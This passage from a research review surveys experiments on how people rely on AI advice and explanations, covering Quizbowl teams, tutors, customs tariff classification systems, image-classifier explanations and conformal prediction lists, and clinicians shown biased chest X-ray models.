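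Evidence doesn't always increase over-reliance. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that lets people inspect the evidence behind answers an AI agent found on the web. When the agent was wrong, 67.9% of participants' answers were correct with the tool and 60.7% without it. When the agent was right, the figures were 96.4% and 89.3%. The overall difference was not statistically significant, so the tool may not have improved accuracy, but there was no sign that it increased over-reliance.

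### Expert players with language models

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two Quizbowl tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, a team of players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterward. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and correct help was available, the team failed to use it in 3.9% of cases. When the first answer was right, the team switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

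When these experts had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, which was about half of all cases, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Most of their under-reliance came from confidence in a wrong answer. Confident teams failed to use correct AI help 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. The rate rose to 64.5% when one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, but there were only 31 such cases.

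A milder gap between experts and novices also appeared among these experienced players. One strong team stood out for relying too little on the model and one weak team for relying on it too much, while teams of middling skill had the best balance.

Teams favored explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question, but these features were poor indicators of whether the answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues were more useful, because players trusted them and they were more often correct. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited such clues. The researchers did not vary the explanations, so better explanations may simply have come with easier questions or better AI agents.

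### Training without greater skill

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants had help from an AI label that was right 80% of the time. Unlike Quizbowl, the task was a yes-or-no choice, but the experiment varied only the explanation.

| Group | Display | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy | Seconds per item |
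|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | Label only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% | 5.9 |
| Tutors | Label and highlights | 65.4% | 20.2% | 70.7% | 11.1 |
| Tutors | Label and written rationale | 75.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% | 10.3 |
| Lay people | Label only | 75.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 6.9 |
| Lay people | Label and highlights | 79.2% | 9.9% | 76.2% | 12.6 |
| Lay people | Label and written rationale | 79.7% | 11.5% | 74.8% | 11.9 |

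Highlights barely changed what the tutors did but made lay people follow the label slightly more, whether it was right or wrong. This resembles the 2019 result, but the effect of highlights on reliance across the two groups was not statistically significant. Written rationales did have a significant effect on reliance. They made people accept more labels, both right and wrong, and the tutors' over-reliance rose by nine percentage points. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both added several seconds per item.

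The over-reliance figures look high partly because the items were hard. Both groups got just over half of these items wrong even without an AI label. A wrong label alone raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

Without AI, the tutors were also no more accurate than lay people (69.6% versus 71.4%). Their training seems to have made them less willing to follow the label without making them better at judging it. Because the label was usually right, lay people ended up more accurate.

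Confidence may therefore explain under-reliance better than skill does. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that earlier research found experts tend to under-rely on AI advice and novices tend to over-rely on it, but it defines an expert as someone who believes they are one. If the same holds in medical coding, coders would be most likely to reject a correct suggestion when they think they already know the code, and most likely to accept a wrong one when the code is unfamiliar. The coding trials did not report reliance separately for familiar and unfamiliar codes.

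## Customs officers and tariff codes: explanations that cite the rule

A highlight in a medical record shows the coder a fact about the patient, but a customs officer checking a suggested tariff code needs both a fact about the product and the rule that makes it decisive, because nearly identical goods can carry different duties. *Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Korea, where the duty is 8% on a television and zero on a computer monitor.

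### How officers find a code

Customs authorities in over 200 countries use codes based on the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. The HS has 5,387 subheadings. Countries add their own digits after the first six, and a full US code has ten. Each product has only one correct code, so assigning codes is a single-label task.

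*Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies* (Grainger, 2024) describes the rules for finding that code. Officers start with the wording of the headings and with the notes to each section and chapter, which are legally binding. If two headings fit, officers use the more specific one. If neither is more specific, they classify a mixture or a set by the material that gives it its essential character. They can also consult past rulings and the Explanatory Notes, a long official manual that isn't binding.

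A product description alone is not enough to choose a tariff code. For example, a wooden table could belong in chapter 44, for articles of wood, or in chapter 94, for furniture. A program could highlight "wooden" or "table", and either word would look like good evidence. The notes to chapter 44 settle the question by assigning wooden furniture to chapter 94.

Even experts disagree about some products. When smartwatches first appeared, some countries charged the 4–10% duty for watches, although wireless communication devices were duty-free. An international committee decided in 2014 that a smartwatch is a communication device, which saved one manufacturer about $13 million a year. Plain mistakes are also common. Grainger cites an estimate by Canada's Auditor General that 20% of the goods entering the country in 2015–16 had the wrong code. One shortcut that practitioners described to Grainger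 is "the software told us", which is a poor defense if an importer has to justify a code in an audit.

### The Korean system

Companies send the Korea Customs Service about 6,000 requests a year to settle a product's code before they declare it. Requests about electrical equipment take longest, at 37.2 days on average. Lee and colleagues worked with the service on a system for that chapter, which has 46 headings and 265 subheadings. The system works in three steps:

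1. A language model reads the product description and proposes headings.
2. The program searches the Explanatory Notes for the proposed heading and retrieves up to seven sentences close to the description.
3. A second language model reads the description together with those sentences and ranks the subheadings.

For the second step, the program scores how well the manual covers the description:

score = Σₘ rarity(dₘ) × maxₖ similarity(dₘ, mₖ)

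Here dₘ is a part of the description and mₖ is a part of the manual. The program pairs each part of the description with the most similar part of the manual and gives rare terms more weight. It keeps adding sentences until they cover all the keywords or it finds no new ones.

The officer sees three headings with confidence scores, the retrieved sentences for each heading, and three subheadings with similar past cases.

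Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,652 recent cases. It ranked the right heading first in 93.6% of them. Adding the retrieved sentences barely changed how often the top subheading was right, from 89.1% to 89.6% of cases. It slightly reduced how often the right subheading was among the top three suggestions, from 95.5% to 93.7%. The drop probably came from cases where the first step chose the wrong heading, so the program took sentences from the wrong part of the manual. The 93.7% is almost the same as the accuracy for headings, which fits this explanation.

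As explanations, the sentences have two weaknesses. They can support the first language model's choice of heading but can't show what caused it, because the model makes that choice before the program uses the manual. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's decisions depend mainly on past cases, whereas experts decide by the rules.

The sentences also come from the manual's entry for the whole heading. The television and the monitor share heading 8528, so a sentence that shows why a product belongs there may not show whether its duty is 8% or zero. Lee and colleagues wanted future versions to choose sentences that relate to the subheading.

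There is little evidence that the retrieved sentences match what experts would cite. The researchers published only one comparison, using an expert decision about a camera. Three of the four retrieved sentences matched sentences quoted in that decision, and the fourth was only the title "PARTS".

### The study with 32 customs experts

A later version covers 925 difficult subheadings and presents its reasons in a document for the officer. In *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested it on 5,000 recent requests, and its top three suggestions included the right subheading for 93.9% of them. For the other 305 or so, an officer would have to reject all three suggestions and find the right code without an explanation to help.

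The researchers also ran a user study with 32 customs experts. They report that suggestions accompanied by reasons can substantially reduce the time and effort officers spend on reviews. The result doesn't show that officers chose more accurate codes. The suggestions alone may have produced most of the saving, because the researchers report the effect of suggestions and reasons together.

Comments from field officers are consistent with this. IBS's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, a project page from the Korean research institute behind the system, quotes four officers. One valued suggestions "that I could have missed", and another thought the list of candidates could help train new staff. None of the four mentions the reasons or the cited sentences. The system's developers also chose which comments to include, so the comments are weak evidence even about trust.

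### Quoting the notes at each stage

Newer systems use the rules to make the decision as well as to justify it. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, divide the task into six stages, each with its own call to a language model or a search program. They follow one product through the stages, a self-adhesive phone screen protector made of a plastic called TPU:

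1. The model extracts the facts that matter for classification, such as the material, the form and the use, and sets aside marketing terms such as "anti-blue-ray".
2. A search finds about 40 possible headings, some for plastic film and some for phone parts.
3. The model reads only the wording of these headings and keeps about ten.
4. It then reads the section and chapter notes, which can rule a heading out, and keeps three. Heading 39.19 ranks first because it specifically names self-adhesive plastic film.
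5. The model chooses the subheading, 3919.90, because the film is not in narrow rolls.
6. It lists three codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, the interpretative rule it applied and word-for-word quotations from the notes.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that has to answer in one step will often choose 3926.90, "other articles of plastics", for this product. That code matches the material but breaks the rule that a specific heading takes precedence over a general one.

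The model receives the notes as input when it ranks the headings, so its citations are more likely to be faithful than the sentences in the first Korean system. Researchers could test this by removing a quoted note and checking whether the ranking changes.

### Scores on tariff benchmarks

Two benchmarks test whether language models can find tariff codes. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built *HSCODECOMP* from 632 products in online shops, often with messy descriptions. For *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) took 200 test cases from US customs rulings and trained their own model on about 18,000 others.

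In *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, Wang, Tan and Chen (2026) built separate sets of simple and hard products. Their system moves down the tariff from general to specific categories and compares the rules for neighboring categories along the way.

| System | Test | Right at six digits | Right at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with product images | HSCodeComp | 60.0% | 29.3% |
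| Best agent in Yang and colleagues, using GPT-5 | HSCodeComp | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HSCodeComp | 64.2% | – |
| GPT-5-Thinking | US rulings | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | US rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simple products | 90.4% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Hard products | 58.3% | – |

Human experts scored 95.0% on ten-digit codes in HSCodeComp. The systems in the table do not use the strongest models now available, so current agents may do considerably better.

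HSCodeComp's answers are also in dispute. Zhang and colleagues examined the 226 products for which their workflow's code differed from HSCodeComp's. They judged the workflow's code better for 96 and HSCodeComp's better for 34, and thought professionals could reasonably disagree about 83. The other 13 had faulty descriptions or labels. The 96 include a TPU screen film, like the one in their example, that HSCodeComp puts in 3926.90. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct raises the workflow's accuracy from 64.2% to about 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues report 85.8%, which their counts don't support.

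This audit conflicts with an earlier check. If all 96 labels are wrong, 15% of the benchmark is wrong, but a senior expert who recoded a random tenth of the products for Yang and colleagues disagreed with only 2% of the labels. The experts who built the benchmark may have shared habits that the rules don't support. The audit may also have favored the workflow, because a language model judged each case first and a human expert then confirmed or overrode its judgment. That expert may have relied too much on the model, as anyone checking a model's output might.

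### What an officer can check with the rule

Another product from Wang and colleagues, a self-adhesive reflective film in rolls more than 20 cm wide, shows why quoting the rule helps. A highlight on "more than 20 cm wide" would mean little to an officer who didn't remember the relevant limit. Under the rule, subheading 3919.10 covers only rolls up to 20 cm wide, and 3919.90 covers the rest. With the rule and the width side by side, the officer can confirm 3919.90 in seconds and see why 3919.10 is wrong.

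A quoted rule also shows which facts are missing from the description, while a highlight can mark only what the description contains. If the description gave no width, the officer would know to ask the importer for it.

The officer can also look up the quotation to check that the rule exists and is worded correctly. This is useful with language models, which can write convincing codes that are not in the tariff.

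Citing rules also helps readers find mistakes in the audit. In one of the 34 cases that Zhang and colleagues count as errors by their workflow, the workflow classified a bicycle padlock under 8301.10, while the benchmark has 8301.40. But the stated reason for the verdict is that 8301.10 specifically names padlocks, which supports the workflow's choice. Either the verdict is wrong or the researchers swapped the two codes. A reader with no customs training can notice the contradiction because the reason cites what each subheading covers.

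### Real rules, wrongly applied

A quotation can be accurate and still support the wrong code. In another case from the audit, the workflow chose 3907.70 for 3D-printer filament that was 1.75 mm thick and made of a plastic called PLA. An officer who looked up that subheading would find PLA named there, but the subheading covers PLA only as a raw material. Plastic filaments more than 1 mm thick belong in heading 39.16, whatever plastic they contain. The explanation left out this rule, so the officer has to know it to catch the error.

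The workflow made a different kind of mistake with an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. One clause excludes certain products from heading 85.42, which covers integrated circuits. The workflow applied this clause too broadly and moved the board to a heading for miscellaneous electrical devices. The officer could read the right clause and still be misled, because the workflow was wrong about whether it covered the board.

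A quoted rule is therefore weaker proof than the drawn path in the earlier maze example, because an officer can confirm the rule and still not know whether another rule overrides it. The workflow's output lists points against each code, which could help if they include the competing rule.

Models often have the right rule or heading available and fail to use it. Zhang and colleagues traced 158 errors at the four-digit level. In 102 of them, the benchmark's heading was still on the shortlist after the model had read the notes, but the model chose another. Wang and colleagues gained only 2.3 percentage points on the hard products by adding full rule texts, exclusions and definitions to short extracts. Yang and colleagues gave three agents the written principles that human experts use to apply the tariff. One agent's accuracy fell by three points, another's rose by less than two, and the third's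 stayed the same.

Training on written reasons may not solve the problem either. To write the reasons for their training examples, Yuvraj and Devarakonda used a language model that already had the correct code from the customs ruling. A system trained on such examples may learn to justify a code instead of testing it.

Past cases can mislead officers too, because the tariff changes. The 2022 edition introduced heading 85.24 for flat display modules, so an older ruling that classed a phone's display as a phone part could be genuine and closely match an officer's case, but still be out of date. The first Korean system reduced this risk by leaving out cases whose codes had changed, but its developers would have to repeat the check after each revision, and the next is due in 2028.

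Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their systems with customs officers. The filament example would suit a trial that varied only the quoted rules, because the code is wrong even though the quotation is accurate and the material matches.

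## Identifying species and objects in images: heatmaps, similar examples and shorter lists

Someone deciding whether a photo shows a Caspian tern or an elegant tern has only the photo and whatever the program displays beside it, whereas a customs officer can look up a rule. In several experiments, people saw the same predictions about images with different explanations. Most of these experiments used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many everyday objects, or CUB, which has 200 bird species. Each image has one correct label. Nearly all the participants were lay people, who could see the evidence but often didn't know enough to judge it.

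### Three ways to explain an image label

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that raised the score for a label. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of a neural network, which holds a coarse grid of responses for each of many visual features. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the response of feature k in one cell of the grid, and let wₖ be how much the label's score rises, on average, when that feature responds more strongly. Then:

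heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The program stretches the grid over the image. A typical grid has 7 × 7 cells, so the heatmap may mark a bird's whole head when only the bill distinguishes two species.

A prototype explanation matches part of the photo to a part of a training photo that looks like it. ProtoPNet learns ten of these training-photo parts, called prototypes, for each of the 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new photo most similar to each prototype, then scores each species using a weighted sum of these similarities. A related model, ProtoTree, arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the photo contains a matching part.

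A nearest-neighbor explanation shows whole training photos. The network turns every photo into a list of numbers, and the program displays the training photos whose numbers are closest to those of the new photo. In some systems these neighbors also decide the label, for instance by majority vote among the closest 20. In others the program looks for neighbors only after the network has made its prediction, so these neighbors can't show what caused the prediction.

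### Telling right from wrong by the explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each, usually hiding the label names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants judged whether a single prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing it.

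| Explanation (birds) | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct species picked from four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. When the model's first choice was wrong, they picked the correct species from four Grad-CAM heatmaps 26.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. More faithful heatmaps did not reliably help. BagNet scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows exactly how much each region contributed. Participants using BagNet did better than those using Grad-CAM on one task and worse on the other.

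Another problem with prototypes is that people and models disagree about which parts look alike. Participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a manipulated model identifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing them with parts of cars. For one photo, its most important match was between the bird's eye and a headlight.

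Every participant in *HIVE* saw explanations, because with neither a label nor an explanation they would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore can't show what an explanation adds when people already see the predicted label. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* hid the models' similarity scores, which may have made prototypes look less useful than they are.

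The participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations over one with them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Heatmaps compared with similar photos

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the baseline that *HIVE* lacked. They asked 320 lay people whether a predicted label was right, using ImageNet and a set of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the model's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photos from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that finds the main object in any picture, so it showed nothing about the classifier's reasons.

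The table covers unaltered photos, half of which the model had labeled wrongly.

| Added to the confidence score | Objects: right labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Heatmap from the separate program | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
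| Three similar photos | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Showing people similar photos helped a little with ImageNet, where most people know what the objects look like. With dog breeds, it made them more willing to accept the model's label, whether it was right or wrong. The closest photos from a wrong breed still look much like the dog being identified, and a lay person can't see the differences an expert would.

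Showing people the separate program's heatmap is close to the test of irrelevant highlights proposed earlier. On ImageNet, people accepted 62.0% of labels with this heatmap and 62.3% with no heatmap, which suggests that they weren't using heatmaps to check the label. For dogs, they accepted somewhat fewer labels, both right and wrong, with this heatmap than with none.

The best display for dogs depends on how often the model is right. In the full dataset, the model labeled about 71% of dog photos correctly and with high confidence. When the researchers weighted their results to match the full dataset, the group shown similar photos had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.9%, even though it missed two-thirds of the wrong labels in the test. A program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% would have scored 81.1%.

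The study also included 11 "expert" users, who were machine-learning researchers, not dog breeders or zoologists. On ImageNet, the six who saw similar photos were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. They gave only 330 answers in total, so the gap could be due to chance.

Researchers often score heatmaps by how well they overlap a box that a person has drawn around the object, much as they compare text highlights with coders' marks. But a heatmap can cover a whole dog without showing which features identify the breed. In this study, overlap was only weakly correlated with whether users judged the label correctly (−0.12 to 0.22), and *HIVE* found similarly weak relationships.

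### Showing which parts match

Similar photos may be more useful if the display also marks what to compare. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that do this. Each finds the 50 training photos closest to the new one, then divides each photo into 49 patches and looks for matches. It ranks the 50 photos again by their five best matches and chooses the most common label among the top 20. The display shows five photos from the chosen class, with colored boxes around the matching patches. The boxes are faithful to the second ranking because the classifier used those patches to compute it.

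About 60 lay people tested each display, again with half the labels wrong. On birds, showing the boxes instead of hiding them raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% with one classifier and from 64.1% to 67.6% with the other. Both gains were statistically significant. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

People who saw boxes from the better of the two classifiers rejected 53.5% of its wrong bird labels. People who saw only a label and a confidence score rejected 41.2%, and people who saw similar photos chosen without matching patches rejected 33.2%. These three groups used different classifiers, so they saw different errors, and some may have been easier to spot. The group with boxes also accepted slightly fewer correct labels than the group with only a label and a score, 86.0% compared with 89.9%.

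The researchers also calculated what would happen if the classifier decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.1 percentage points over the classifier alone. On birds, it raised accuracy by 0.02 points, so lay people contributed almost nothing.

### Photos of the rival species

All the similar photos in these experiments came from the predicted class, so people never saw the species that the model might have confused with it. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed one group five photos of the predicted species and another group one photo from each of the model's five most probable species. The 60 participants were lay people from the researchers' university, and both groups judged predictions from the same model.

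| Photos shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Five most probable species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

Photos of rivals more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but also made people doubt more of the correct labels. The overall gain depends on the test having as many wrong labels as right ones. At the rates in the table, photos of rivals improve accuracy only if the model is right less than about 71% of the time. This model was right on 88.6% of the bird photos. At that level, participants would have judged about 83% of labels correctly with photos of the predicted species and 76% with photos of rivals, while someone who accepted every label would have scored 88.6%. These figures are rough because people might become less suspicious if errors were that rare.

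People running a wildlife survey might still prefer the display that shows rival labels, if a false record does more harm than rechecking a correct one.

Showing the five candidate species may also help people find the right label after rejecting a wrong one, since the correct species is often among them. But the researchers asked only whether the first label was right, so they didn't measure how many people could have picked the correct species.

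### Newer studies and trained naturalists

The classifiers in these experiments are outdated, and their error rates are a poor guide to current models. How people respond to explanations may have changed less. *EPIC* (2025) tested a newer kind of prototype explanation on ImageNet and birds, and its users again tended to agree with right predictions but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to distinguish an explanation based on the model's most probable classes from one based on random classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet but less well on birds.

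There is little evidence on how explanations affect people who already know the species. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, who ranged from beginners to people who knew a lot about birds. They commented on mock-ups of heatmaps, similar photos and prototypes, so the study describes what users want and doesn't measure how accurately they identify birds. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given trained naturalists the same predictions with and without explanations.

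Experts might not judge photos much better than non-experts in such an experiment. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016), in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, asked people whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee, with no AI involved. Experts and non-experts were about equally accurate, both below 60%. The experts were more consistent, though, and more cautious about giving a definite answer. That caution could help them resist a classifier's wrong labels, but it could also lead them to reject correct ones.

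### A list that usually contains the answer

Instead of explaining one label, a program can offer several. A standard suggestion list always has the same length, so it is too long for easy photos and too short for hard ones. Conformal prediction is a method for making lists that vary in length and contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the basic recipe, which needs a set of labeled photos that the model did not train on:

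1. For each of these n photos, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of misses, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new photo, list every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

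Suppose the model gave the correct species in nine photos probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For lists that miss the correct species at most 20% of the time, the cutoff is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. The program therefore lists every species with a probability of at least 0.30.

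If a new photo gets 0.92 for Caspian tern, the list has one name. If it gets 0.44 for Caspian tern, 0.36 for elegant tern and 0.15 for royal tern, the list has two. The method works because a new photo's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine known scores, and in eight of those it is no higher than the cutoff.

The rate holds only on average, not for each photo or each species, and only if the new photos come from the same source as the old ones. The basic method can also produce an empty list, which would happen here if no species reached 0.30.

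### How people used the lists

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested conformal lists with 600 lay people, who could choose any of 1,000 ImageNet labels. Each person labeled 16 photos with no help, the model's top label, its top ten, or a conformal list designed to contain the correct label 95% of the time. Most of the photos had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. The researchers classed photos as easy or hard by how well the model classified them.

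| Photos | Average length of conformal list | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unaltered, hard, shorter lists | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer lists | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

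The fourth row measures error recovery directly, because the model's top label was wrong for every photo in that group. People who saw the wrong label found the right one 16.9% of the time, less often than people with no help. People given a conformal list found it 45.1% of the time. The lists contained the answer for 90% of these photos, so people still overlooked it about half the time.

For easy photos, showing only the top label worked best, because it was always right and the other names were a distraction. In the last row, lists of about 91 names worked no better than giving no help.

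The comparison is also flawed because the displays with one or ten labels included the model's probabilities and the conformal lists did not. Leaving out the probabilities may be why people did worse with conformal lists on easy photos, and it may have helped them on hard ones, where the probabilities were misleading.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, giving people either a conformal list or the model's top three labels. They set the conformal lists to contain the correct answer about as often as the top three did. Neither display showed probabilities or the model's ranking. In the main experiment, 450 people from the general population identified objects shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences.

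Conformal lists led to significantly higher accuracy on all three tasks. For emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal lists helped most when they had only one label, which showed people that the model was confident. Lists did not consistently save time. These tasks had only 10 or 20 possible labels, so the results may not hold for thousands. On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was right more often than the people it was helping.

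Some researchers propose restricting people to the labels on the list. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which this restriction improved experts' accuracy, but Cresswell and colleagues note that the experts in that study were simulated. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later experiment with real people and 16 labels also supported the restriction. The drawback is that people can't correct the error when the list omits the right answer.

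### When a list helps more than a reason

Explaining a wrong label can at best lead the user to reject it, while a list of likely labels may contain the right one. This is a large advantage when the correct label usually ranks close behind the wrong one. The best bird classifier that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues started from ranked the correct species first for 85.8% of photos, and they report that the correct species can be in the top ten for 98.6%. At those rates, a list of ten would include the correct species for about nine in ten of the photos the classifier misidentified.

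But the user has to recognize the right answer in the list. Most people can pick "computer mouse" from a list of household objects, but a list with both Caspian tern and elegant tern is little help to someone who can't tell them apart, and neither is a list with three heart failure codes. That person also needs a reason, preferably one that shows how the options differ. None of these experiments gave one group a list and another group a reason for the same predictions, so the size of either advantage is unknown.

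A bare list also doesn't show how much more likely one label is than another. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that this makes it unclear how a person should best use the list.

Rare species are difficult for both approaches. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, on 10,000 photos of Colombian vertebrates. For species with few photos online, its predicted accuracy was 6–12% in most animal groups and 41% for mammals. A program also has few similar photos of these species to show users.

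Conformal lists can hide this weakness, because lists that contain the correct species for 95% of all photos could still miss a rare species every time. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) tested an adjustment for how common each species is on two large collections of species photos. The adjustment improved results for the species with the lowest accuracy and made them only slightly worse for those with the highest. However, the users were simulated, and one of them always chose the correct species if it was on the list, which the people in the ImageNet experiment often failed to do.

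## Clinicians given right and wrong diagnoses, with and without explanations

Clinicians who read chest X-rays have relevant training, which most people in the image experiments lacked. Experiments with these clinicians are therefore a better test of whether professionals use a model's explanations to catch its mistakes.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

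The clinicians judged the first two cases unaided. In the next six, they also saw a model's rating for the diseases. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of these cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. In the last case, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

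One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another model predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmaps marked body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

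| Help | Accuracy | Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model, ratings only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model, ratings and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, ratings only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, ratings and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The unaided accuracy has a confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the loss caused by the biased models, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it. With the accurate model, the heatmaps' extra 1.5 points could also be due to chance.

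The loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have. On these figures, ratings stop being useful overall once about 20% of cases resemble the biased ones, or about 33% if the ratings come with heatmaps.

### Why the heatmaps did not work as a warning

This was a favorable test for explanations because the heatmaps showed the model's shortcut, whereas the highlight in the earlier cardiology ward example hid it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong areas of the image and stop relying on it.

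Many clinicians may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants were unaware that patients' demographics could systematically bias an AI system. A clinician unaware of this could attribute a bright patch over the spine to an imprecise heatmap.

Because the heatmap marks bones but doesn't mention age, the clinician also has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is treating age as if it were pneumonia. A sentence saying that the model gave a high rating because the patient is over 80 would be much easier to question.

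A clinician who recognized the problem and ignored the rating would still have had to diagnose the patient from the X-ray and the other findings, and clinicians without help were right only 73% of the time. Even a perfect warning would probably have restored accuracy only to about that level.

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, but Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. Their participants were younger than average, though, and answered an online survey. Specialists who read images for a living might understand heatmaps better. But an editorial published with the study warned that time pressure in hospitals would probably make clinicians defer to a model even more.

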